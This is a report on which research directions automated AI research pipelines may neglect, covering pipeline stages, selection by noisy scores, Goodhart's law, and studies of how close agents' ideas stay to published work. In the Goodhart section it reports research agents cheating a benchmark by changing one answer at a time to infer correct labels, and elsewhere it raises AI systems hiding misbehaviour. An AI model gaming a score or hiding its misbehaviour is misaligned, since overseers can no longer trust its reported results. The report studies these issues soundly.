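# Which research directions automated AI research pipelines would neglect

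## What an automated research pipeline is and what counts as neglect

An automated research pipeline is a system in which AI agents carry out most steps of research, from choosing an idea to reporting a result. These agents, usually called research agents, are AI models that work through research steps on their own, using tools such as search, code and computing hardware. Machine learning is the natural first field for them because its experiments are computer programs, which an agent can write and run, and whose results it can read, without anyone doing laboratory work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that by January 2026 AI systems had become a growing part of the research pipeline at leading AI companies.

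Research agents do best where a number shows whether an idea worked. Much research has no such measure, and it may be neglected if more of the field comes to work through pipelines. This concern is most pressing in AI safety. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to speed up. If AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour, researchers may not be able to tell whether safety is improving. How far the concern holds depends on what happens inside a pipeline and on what counts as neglect.

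### The stages of a pipeline

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) divides the research process into ten stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own use of agents, divides it into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Seven stages are enough to follow one project from start to finish.

A hypothetical company has a chatbot that apologises and changes its correct answers when users dispute them. A manager chooses this problem as a research topic and sets a budget of computing time.

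1. **Reading the literature.** An agent searches for papers on the habit, which researchers call sycophancy. The search engine's ranking decides which papers reach the agent, and the agent decides which sixty to summarise.
2. **Proposing ideas.** Working from the summaries, several agents write 200 short proposals. Most are changes to the chatbot's training. Proposal 141 is a different sort of thing: find out why the chatbot gives way at all, and whether it has lost confidence in its answer or merely defers. A person wrote the prompt that tells the agents what kind of proposal to write.
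3. **Filtering.** Experiments cost money, so an idea filter ranks the proposals and decides which are worth running. In this company the filter is another model, with instructions to estimate how much each proposal would reduce the giving way. The top twelve continue. Nobody can put such a figure on proposal 141, and it ends up near the bottom. A filter with other instructions might have kept it.
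4. **Running experiments.** Agents write the code and train twelve versions of the chatbot. A monitoring program stops four of them when their training goes wrong.
5. **Scoring.** The remaining eight go through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare methods. This one has 1,000 questions on which a simulated user disputes a right answer, and it counts how often the chatbot gives up that answer. A program keeps the best three versions.
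6. **Writing up.** An agent drafts a report. An automated reviewer sends it back twice, and then a human researcher decides whether to circulate it.
7. **Feeding results back.** The three best versions become the starting point for new proposals, and the manager decides whether to pay for another round. Changing a method repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score is known as hill-climbing.

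People decide the topic, the benchmark, the wording of the prompts, whether to release the report and the budget for another round, and programs decide the rest. The choice of benchmark affects more of the pipeline than the other human decisions, because the filter, the scoring and the next round's starting point all depend on it.

Real systems split the work in roughly this way. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems that their makers had described publicly, and 21 of them involved a person at one or more points, for example to supply the topic or approve each step. Nine fed their results back into the next step. In seven of those nine, an internal signal such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer triggered the next step. Only one used an outside check, physical measurement, to choose its next experiment. It was a materials-science system from 2020, which predates today's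 language-model agents. These counts are rough. When a second person re-labelled ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two labellers agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time. The survey also leaves out systems that companies run privately.

### Scored and unscored work

Scored work is research whose success one can read off a number or an automatic check soon after the experiment. Three examples:

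- Making a program that trains a small AI model run faster while it still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sets this task for every new Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of June 2026, the average speed-up went from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
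- Training a small language model further so that it answers more of a fixed set of questions correctly.
- Proving a theorem written in a formal language. A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. It is one kind of verifier, meaning a program that checks a result automatically; a suite of software tests is another.

Unscored work is research whose success no agreed number or check can show, so that people must judge it. For instance:

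- Designing a new test of AI systems that is worth running.
- Explaining why a model behaves as it does, as proposal 141 would have done.
- Working out what a word such as "deception" should mean for a machine, before anybody tries to measure it.

The division is a matter of degree. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the strongest checks, followed by tests that run as code and physical measurements, with human judgement, weak signals and the opinion of another model at the bottom. In their ranking, coding and running experiments have fairly strong checks, while proposing ideas and reviewing results have weak ones. Checks are therefore weakest at the start of a pipeline, where somebody decides what is worth studying, and at the end, where somebody decides whether a finding is real.

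Work is also unscored for a pipeline if grading it takes too much expert time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The grades were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. Each grade required an expert who had spent months on the question and could give days to the review, which is why the team managed only two papers. An agent can't hill-climb on a score that arrives once and takes that much expert time.

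Most projects are only partly scored. The invented company has a score for how often its chatbot abandons correct answers, but none for whether it is frank with people. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, and it could improve a good deal while the chatbot kept flattering users about their business plans.

### Four meanings of neglect

People who say that automation will lead to the neglect of some line of research can mean at least four things, which an example with numbers helps to distinguish. Suppose the company had ten researchers before it used agents. Two studied why chatbots flatter people, and eight worked on raising scores. A year later, people and agents together do forty workdays of research each day, and three of the forty go to studying why chatbots flatter people.

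Neglect can mean **less total effort** than before. By this measure, the question of why has not been neglected, since the time spent on it rose from two workdays to three. The evidence for this kind of neglect is how the number of people working on a topic, the computing it gets and the hours researchers give it change over time. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track headcount, the distribution of computing and the use of researchers' time, but for a wider purpose. They want to see how far automation has gone and whether safety keeps pace.

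Neglect can mean **a smaller share of effort**. By this definition the question is neglected, because its share fell from 20% to 7.5%. The share can be measured by dividing the same counts by the total. OpenAI has published similar data for its own agents. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced, although every category of research activity grew between January and August 2026. But this data is divided by type of activity, not by topic, and it leaves out the planning that people do themselves. A falling share can also be harmless. If agents can do scored work with very few resources, it makes sense to do much more of it.

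A direction can be neglected in the sense that it gets **less effort than its value warrants**. This is the case if a workday now spent on scored work would do more good spent on the question of why. No count can settle that, but relevant evidence would include experts' comparisons of what the next month of work would achieve in each direction, good proposals that nobody takes up, and failures that more work in the neglected direction would have prevented. Reasonable people will interpret this evidence differently because they disagree about value. A direction can be neglected in this sense even while its share of effort grows, if AI advances so fast that the answer becomes urgent.

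**Substitution** occurs when researchers study a scored proxy under a direction's name and leave its main question alone. The company might report three teams working on sycophancy, all of them lowering the rate on the same benchmark. Counting work by topic would not reveal the neglect. To find it, one has to compare what the work measures with what the direction was meant to learn, and ask experts whether the better score has brought the question any closer to an answer. Testing the improved chatbot in situations the benchmark doesn't cover would also help.

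In this report, "neglect" without qualification has the third meaning, that a direction receives less effort than its value warrants, even if its total effort grows. We use this meaning because it bears on what anybody should do. Substitution is one form of neglect in this sense. The first two meanings are easier to measure, and a fall in either measure is a reason to look harder but does not establish neglect.

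"Effort" is also ambiguous, because a workday by an agent is not equivalent to a workday by a person. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a larger part of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents take over the others. If that happens, unscored work could shrink as a share of all effort while growing as a share of human effort. Which share matters would depend on how much agents can contribute to unscored work.

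### How far automation has come by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas in May the agents' total running time had still been below the humans' total working time. Over the preceding six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures from November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but results varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex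 coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

The closest outside look at one company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The focus on well-defined tasks matters for neglect, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI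 capabilities accelerated* similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

Models look weaker on direct tests of judgement. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on either research question. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that an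 AI had written them, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which has since been succeeded by newer models.

Models' judgement is improving, though. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a session off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out then compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% for its best of April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments at which the human choice was poor, so the figures don't show that models choose better than people, but the rise between them is a reason not to treat today's weak spots as fixed.

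No field yet relies entirely on pipelines. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. Any claim about which directions pipelines would neglect is therefore a forecast based on indirect evidence. Some of that evidence comes from parts of pipelines, such as what agents propose or what an idea filter ranks highly, but a person may correct a bias in one part before the next stage. Some comes from earlier automation such as AutoML, software that searches for good model designs, which has a longer record but searched much more narrowly. The rest comes from human research, where benchmarks and citations influenced the choice of topics long before there were agents. But human researchers also get bored with a benchmark or follow a hunch that the numbers don't support, and it isn't obvious whether agents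 would do so more or less often.

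## Why selection by score disadvantages work that is hard to measure

An automated research pipeline can pass over hard-to-measure work even if none of its builders prefer scored work. All it takes is an idea filter that applies the same standard to every idea but has better information about some than others. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### A fair filter that still neglects

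Suppose research agents propose 1,000 ideas that are easy to measure and 1,000 that are hard to measure, and the two groups are equally good. In each group, the true value V of an idea follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 159 ideas have a V above 1.

The filter selects ideas using only a score S, which equals an idea's value V plus random noise with standard deviation σ. We set σ to 0.5 for easy-to-measure ideas and 3 for hard-to-measure ones, whose noise is therefore usually larger than their value.

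A sensible filter discounts noisy scores. If a hard-to-measure idea scores 3, most of that is probably luck. The best estimate of an idea's value, given its score, is

E[V | S] = S / (1 + σ²)

The filter therefore divides the scores of easy-to-measure ideas by 1.25 and those of hard-to-measure ideas by 10. The resulting estimates are right on average in both groups, but their standard deviation, 1/√(1 + σ²), is 0.89 for easy-to-measure ideas and 0.32 for hard-to-measure ones. Estimates for hard-to-measure ideas stay close to 0 because there is rarely enough evidence that one of them is outstanding.

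The pipeline then runs every idea whose estimate is above a bar:

| Bar | Easy-to-measure ideas that pass, of 1,000 | Hard-to-measure ideas that pass, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 1 |
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| −0.5 | 712 | 943 |

With a bar of 1, nearly all of the 159 valuable hard-to-measure ideas go unused. Someone who knew every idea's value V would run equal numbers from both groups, so the hard-to-measure group gets less effort than its value warrants. Still, given only the scores, no other rule would pick a more valuable set of ideas.

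Reserving places for hard-to-measure work therefore lowers the average value of the ideas selected. Suppose a company can run 12 of 200 ideas, and 100 of the 200 are hard to measure. Selection by score would choose one of those 100 in only about one round in twenty. If a manager reserved six places for them, each idea admitted this way would be worth about 0.6 less, on average, than the idea it replaced. Better measurement would help without this loss. So would cheap trial runs, if a trial revealed an idea's true value, because the manager could then drop the failures and keep the rare successes. Such trials are seldom possible for hard-to-measure work, because people often can't tell whether a project was good even after it is finished.

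Economists have used this model to study hiring since Edmund Phelps introduced it in 1972. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) considered the case where two groups of workers have equal ability but a test is less reliable for one of them. If employers hire everybody and pay each worker according to expected ability, the two groups earn the same on average. A gap appears when employers hire only from the top, a variant Aigner and Cain credit to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, and employers hire only people whose expected ability is above average. Half of the well-measured group gets jobs, and nobody from the other group does. Aigner and Cain thought this fitted college admissions better than the labour market. Filtering research ideas is much like college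 admissions, because each idea usually either gets run or doesn't.

The disadvantage grows as more candidates compete for each place. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which one group can send employers more signals of its ability than another. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group fills every job approaches one.

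### When the effect reverses

The bottom row of the table, where the bar is −0.5, shows the opposite outcome. About 94% of the hard-to-measure ideas pass, compared with only 71% of the easy-to-measure ones. The filter's scores rarely provide enough evidence that a hard-to-measure idea is bad, just as they rarely provide enough that one is excellent. *Diversity in the Workplace* (Morgan and Vardy, 2009) found the same reversal in a model of employers who interview candidates one after another. Candidates with noisier signals are underrepresented when employers are selective and overrepresented when employers are unselective enough.

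If research becomes cheap enough, then, a fair filter could end up passing a larger share of hard-to-measure ideas. But this is a demanding condition, since in the example it requires the pipeline to run more than half of everything its agents propose. Agents make experiments cheaper, which lets the pipeline run a larger share of proposals, but they also make proposals easier to produce, and that share shrinks if proposals multiply faster than the computing budget. The pipeline also has to find out whether each idea worked. For unscored work this takes expert time, as in the two papers where expert grading of the agents' attempts took days, and cheaper computing doesn't make expert time cheaper.

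### Rewarding one task among several

The filter also discourages work on hard-to-measure ideas before anybody submits them. In the example, improving an idea by 1 raises its expected estimate by 0.8 if it is easy to measure but only 0.1 if it is hard to measure. Fang and Moro report a similar result by Lundberg and Startz, in which workers invest less in their skills when employers measure their ability less reliably, because the investment earns them less.

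In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask what an employer should do when only some parts of a job can be measured. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics said teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, task 1, and an unmeasured one, task 2. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

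α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measurement, σ². If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured task matters more and can even be negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus.

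Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using a building contractor as the example. Suppose the contractor can move attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, such as care over details, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. People will do some work without any bonus, and up to that point they don't mind how they divide it, so the customer can ask for a sensible division. But if the customer offers any bonus for the measured task, however small, the contractor puts all of the effort into that task and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage.

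Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. If developers reward a research agent only when a verifier accepts its work, the reward works like a bonus for the measured task. The agent gets credit for code that passes its tests but not for noticing that the experiment answers the wrong question. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the training should shift the agent's effort towards whatever the verifier checks.

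The analogy is imperfect because a person on a fixed wage still does useful work, whereas a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning without a reward. Developers therefore can't follow the advice to drop the bonus without losing the benefit of the training. The sign of C₁₂ for a model is also unknown. If it is negative, training on scored work will help with unscored work as well. Practice at checkable tasks might improve judgement, for example, as years of debugging can teach a programmer which designs will fail. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which newer models did better than older ones, is consistent with this, but the newer models differed in other ways too.

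### Goodhart's law

So far the score has been noisy, but a higher score has always meant a better idea on average. That may not remain true under selection pressure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) cites the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control.

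Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest-scoring option is usually worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat and says to "just use Bayes!" The fair filter above does this by discounting noisy scores. Without the discount, and with the bar at 1, it would run 376 of the 1,000 hard-to-measure ideas, and the average true value of those 376 would be only 0.32. The standard cure for this form of Goodhart's law therefore also keeps hard-to-measure ideas out.

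Discounting works less well when the errors are sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation as the filter, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. That analysis assumes the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and find the same kind of effect when extreme values are rare in both the goal and the error. They also give an example in which only the error has a heavy tail and optimising the measure too hard does damage.

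Some evidence suggests that noise isn't the whole problem in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared an imperfect proxy reward with a "gold" reward that stood in for the real goal. The gold reward did not keep rising with the proxy reward, as it would have if independent noise were the proxy's only fault. The explanation might be heavy-tailed noise or another of the four mechanisms, such as extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the correlation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

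Hill-climbing selects for higher scores round after round. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score ran from 0 for no improvement on the weak model to 1 for results as good as training on the correct answers. Two researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. But agents also found ways to cheat, for instance by changing one answer at a time and working out the correct label from the change in the score. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, although they suspect their adaptation of the method was partly at fault. The danger in a result like this is that work that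 scores well will replace work that is hard to measure.

### When many researchers consult the same AI

A field can also narrow because its researchers all take the same advice. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of 100 researchers who looked for the best way to solve a problem. A research strategy consisted of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to adopt a certain method, which allows about a million strategies. Because the value of each decision depended on several others (five or nine, depending on the simulation), a researcher who made one improvement at a time could get stuck on a strategy that no single change improved, even though much better strategies existed.

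In each round, a simulated researcher did one of three things:

- With a probability of 10% or 20%, look at the most successful of their contacts and copy that strategy if it was better than their own.
- Otherwise, at a rate that the simulation varied, ask the AI for advice and follow it if it helped.
- Otherwise, change one decision at random within their own specialism and keep the change if it helped.

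The AI could advise on only ten of the 20 decisions. In the basic version, it recommended that everyone copy the ten choices of whoever was doing best at the time.

This shared AI cut the diversity of strategies by about 25% on average, compared with communities that had no AI. Nearly every community eventually settled on one strategy anyway, but alternative approaches disappeared sooner with the AI. Diversity fell partly because researchers copied an early success before anybody had found something better. Researchers also used up rounds on advice that didn't suit the rest of their strategy instead of exploring. Moderate use still gave better results than no AI if the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten. If the two sets were closely linked, the AI made little difference at best and did harm when researchers used it often. Communities of researchers with broad expertise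 made faster progress at first but often ended up worse off than they would have without AI.

Personalised advice, in which the AI worked out which of their ten decisions each researcher should change next, did better. It improved results across a wide range of conditions, and at low rates of use it kept diversity as high as in communities without AI, or slightly higher. An earlier simulation by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, had more mixed results. Personalised AI worked best when researchers consulted it at 25% of their opportunities. At 75%, the community settled too early on a worse strategy. Communities where only half the researchers had AI held up better, apparently because the other half kept exploring.

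These results apply only loosely to real pipelines. The personalised AI knew exactly how much each change would help, which no real system does. More importantly, every simulated researcher could tell at once whether a new strategy was better, so the model contains no unscored work. The model shows how a field might abandon good approaches too early even when everybody can measure success perfectly. Finding out whether real agents' ideas cluster this way requires direct measurement.

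### Does automation free people for unscored work?

The main reply to these arguments is that handing scored work to agents gives people more time for other work. Wen and colleagues, writing about alignment, argue that time a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment."

Theory gives the reply some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can divide tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. Strong rewards for scored work then don't draw effort away from unscored work, because different workers do each kind. Agents and people could divide research in the same way. In the simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, the gains from personalised AI were markedly larger when researchers concentrated on the decisions that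 the AI couldn't advise on.

But the reply assumes that agents replace people in scored work, when they might instead make people more productive at it. Suppose that eight of a company's ten researchers do scored work and two do unscored work. If agents take over the scored work completely, all eight can move to unscored work. But if the agents still need direction, a researcher who used to make one unit of measurable progress in a day might make four with their help, while a day of unscored work achieves only what it did before. A manager then has more reason than before to keep the eight on scored work, at least until further gains in the scores stop being worth much. OpenAI's figures on how often people step in suggest that many of the longer tasks still need human direction, though the reply becomes stronger as agents need less help.

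Researchers will also spend some of the time they save on keeping the agents busy. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws. Designing a good evaluation is unscored work, so this would shift researchers' effort towards judgement. But they would use that judgement to produce more scored work, which wouldn't help with questions for which nobody can design a score. Wen and colleagues measured only what their agents achieved, so their experiment doesn't show whether researchers spent any of the time they saved on vaguer, more speculative work.

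Whether those bets receive it depends largely on budgets. If a company funds work according to its measurable results, it will spend its savings on more agents and more scored experiments. The reply holds only if somebody sets aside salaries, computing and expert reviewers' time for unscored work in advance, rather than making each project compete with scored ones by the same standard. In the selection model, this can lower the expected value of what gets done, so a manager would need a reason to think the filter undervalues unscored work, for instance because its estimates miss the harm that an unanswered safety question could do.

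The same selection problem arises in hiring. A researcher who has spent three years on a conceptual question is harder to assess than one who holds a benchmark record, and a very selective employer will tend to pass over the first even if it has no preference between the two kinds of work. Morgan and Vardy found that candidates with noisier signals do better when firing is cheaper. Short fellowships or small grants that a funder can easily end might similarly help researchers whose work is hard to assess, provided the funding lasts long enough for somebody to judge the work.

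Even when a laboratory funds work that is hard to measure, prestige can draw researchers away from it. A researcher on a fixed salary gets no bonus for raising a score, but publications and job offers may still depend on measurable results. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure, because workers who get no visible reward from that job will drift towards activities that reward them. A laboratory can hardly forbid its staff to care about their reputations. It can promote people for unscored work on the judgement of experts who have read it closely, but if other employers continue to hire by benchmark results, some of its researchers will go back to scored work anyway.

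## How research agents generate ideas close to published work

The simulations of shared AI advice did not settle whether real agents' ideas cluster. Researchers have tested this by collecting agents' ideas and comparing them with what people later published. Agents mostly stay close to the papers they start from, and they seem to change the method far more often than the research question.

### From seed papers to a proposal

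A research agent usually starts with a few existing papers, called seed papers, and may see only their titles and abstracts. Some systems settle on an idea before any experiment begins. Others, according to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), come up with ideas during the experiments, each one a change to a program that already works. Five designs show how systems of the first kind differ:

- In zero-shot prompting, a model reads the seed papers and writes a proposal straight away.
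- The AI Scientist works in five rounds. In each round it either searches the literature or writes a revised proposal.
- ResearchAgent writes a problem, then a method, then an experiment. It drafts each part twice, and a second model's scores decide which draft to keep.
- Agent Laboratory has one model play a postdoctoral researcher and another a PhD student, who discuss the topic until the postdoc submits a plan.
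- Co-Scientist generates competing hypotheses, criticises them, ranks them in a tournament, revises the leaders and merges the results into one proposal.

These designs can produce very similar ideas. In one trial, all five received the same seed papers on AI models that learn from networks, such as molecules or road maps. These models have trouble combining information from distant parts of a network. One seed paper used random walks through the network, and another used a technique called polynomial attention. Zero-shot prompting produced "PolyWalker", which replaces the random-walk component with polynomial attention. ResearchAgent produced "PolyWalk-LR", which uses both. The other three designs also addressed the same problem by rearranging or replacing parts of the seed papers' methods.

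Every step of a pipeline can keep ideas close to published work. The seed papers set the subject, and ResearchAgent is instructed to keep the main one as the focal point. The agent bases its search queries on the seed papers, so its searches mostly return more work on the same subject. The AI Scientist is instructed to propose simple experiments that a university laboratory could afford. When it criticises its draft, it is instructed to "stick to the spirit of the original idea" unless something is clearly wrong. Co-Scientist's tournament compares hypotheses on novelty, significance, feasibility and testability, and a hypothesis that nobody yet knows how to test will do badly on the last two.

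The emphasis on feasibility shows in the ideas such systems generate. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* ran their idea-generating stages in isolation and found that the resulting ideas were the most feasible of those it compared. When The AI Scientist ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its ideas were also the least original.

### Comparing 219,655 ideas with human papers

In a 2026 experiment, researchers ran all five designs on the same sets of seed papers. They grouped papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas by shared references, then drew 11,520 sets of five papers from 2020 to 2025. Four open-weight models worked through every set with every design, and GPT-5.4 worked through a sample from 2022. This produced 219,655 usable ideas. The search tool returned only papers that existed at the time of the seed papers, so the agents couldn't look up later work.

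An AI model then reduced each idea and each human paper to a research question and a method. An embedding model turned that text into a vector **e**, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. The distance between texts x and y is 1 − **e**ₓ·**e**ᵧ, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. The experiment used four measures:

- **Breadth** is the average distance between all pairs of ideas, or all pairs of human papers, in the same research area.
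- **Distance from the seed papers** is 1 − **e**ₓ·**c**, where **c** is the average of the five seed papers' vectors, rescaled to length 1. The human papers here are follow-up papers that cite at least one of the five.
- **Coverage of next-year topics** is |K ∩ F| / |F|. F is the most frequent 10% of keywords in the field's papers from the following year, and K is the set of all keywords in the ideas or follow-up papers.
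- **Estimated impact** is the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers in the area, after adjustment for area and year.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next-year topics | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Agents' ideas stayed closer to the seed papers than human follow-up work did in all 12 fields. They were also narrower in every field except mathematics, where they were broader by a statistically insignificant 0.008. More elaborate agent designs didn't close these gaps. Zero-shot prompting, the only design without a search tool, stayed closest to its seed papers, which suggests searching helps a little. Larger models weren't reliably better either. On next-year topics, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell about 3 percentage points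 short of human papers, while the much larger Gemma-4-31B fell 13 points short.

The researchers also had a model check whether each idea's question and methods already appeared in the seed papers. In this check, 90.4% of the ideas had a new method, but only 10.5% had a new question. Agents almost always kept an existing question in engineering and the natural sciences (including computer science) and raised new ones considerably more often in sociology and business.

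If the 10.5% is right, the person who picks the seed papers largely decides which questions a pipeline studies. But the figure is shaky, because the three models that independently labelled the ideas all agreed on only 74% of the question labels. That is close to the 72% or so expected if each had called 10.5% of questions new at random. New questions could still be rare, but the labels may be a poor guide to which ideas contain one. There is also no matching figure for human follow-up papers, which may keep the old question most of the time too.

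### Problems with the comparison

About 99% of the runs used open models far smaller than the ones leading companies use for research. GPT-5.4's ideas matched human papers on estimated impact (0.472 against 0.464) but covered a narrower range. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification* collected more than 300,000 ideas from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high increased the distance between ideas on the same keyword by 13% to 36%, and changing the prompt at low effort did about as well with far less computing. So some of the narrowness depends on settings that developers can change, but it probably won't disappear just because models improve. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found diminishing returns in diversity from stronger, highly aligned models, and Anthropic's alignment agents also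 lost diversity as they worked.

Distance between texts is also a crude measure of distance between ideas. For example, a proposal to show that random walks make no difference would share most of its words with a proposal to improve random walks, so it would count as close to the seed papers even though its question is quite different.

The impact estimate is even weaker, because among human papers the citations of a paper's neighbours had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with the paper's own citations, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in rank. The pooled gap of 21% may also be too large, since analysing the five designs separately gave gaps of only 13% to 16%.

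Human follow-up papers are a demanding standard for the agents, which had five abstracts and perhaps a search tool, whereas the human researchers had whole papers, colleagues and often early results. A follow-up paper may also be further from the seed paper because it cites it only in passing and is about something else. The measure of next-year topics, meanwhile, rewards agreement with where the field went. An agent that proposed excellent work in a direction that people neglect would score badly, so low coverage is not in itself evidence of neglect.

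The finding that agents' ideas stay close to their seed papers is still credible, because it holds for every field, design and model tested. But it is not known how close the ideas would be if the best current models were given as much to read as a human researcher.

### Null hypotheses, negative results and replication

Agents may also leave out particular kinds of idea, such as null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. For example, one paper's hypothesis was that changing the political mix of people's social-media feeds for six months would not alter their dislike of the opposing party. Given the same question, GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce the dislike, and OpenAI's o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

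In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI hypotheses across 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle behind each paper, removed the human authors' answer, and asked 26 models to propose as many hypotheses as the human authors had. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 103. Of the models tested on that sample, the one with the most null hypotheses proposed them in 33 papers, and several others did so in only one. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, no model did.

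Giving the models the paper's introduction, or access to the web, didn't close the gap. One possible cause is that scientists seldom publish null results, so models rarely see them in training. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for novel, "publishable" hypotheses, and null hypotheses are harder to publish. Some of the human authors may also have had the advantage of knowing from early results that an effect was missing.

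Seven of the 26 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Their hypotheses were about as varied as those of human authors, while the other models' hypotheses clustered together. But two of the reasoning models, o1 and o3, were among the least likely to propose a null hypothesis. A set of ideas can therefore look as varied as human work and still almost entirely lack one kind of hypothesis.

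A difference in tasks may explain why this finding about variety seems to conflict with the narrowness of the larger collection of ideas. Bao and colleagues supplied a question from a human paper and asked for answers, whereas the agents in the other experiment had to find their own question. Reasoning models may be good at varying their answers but less good at moving away from the question they start with.

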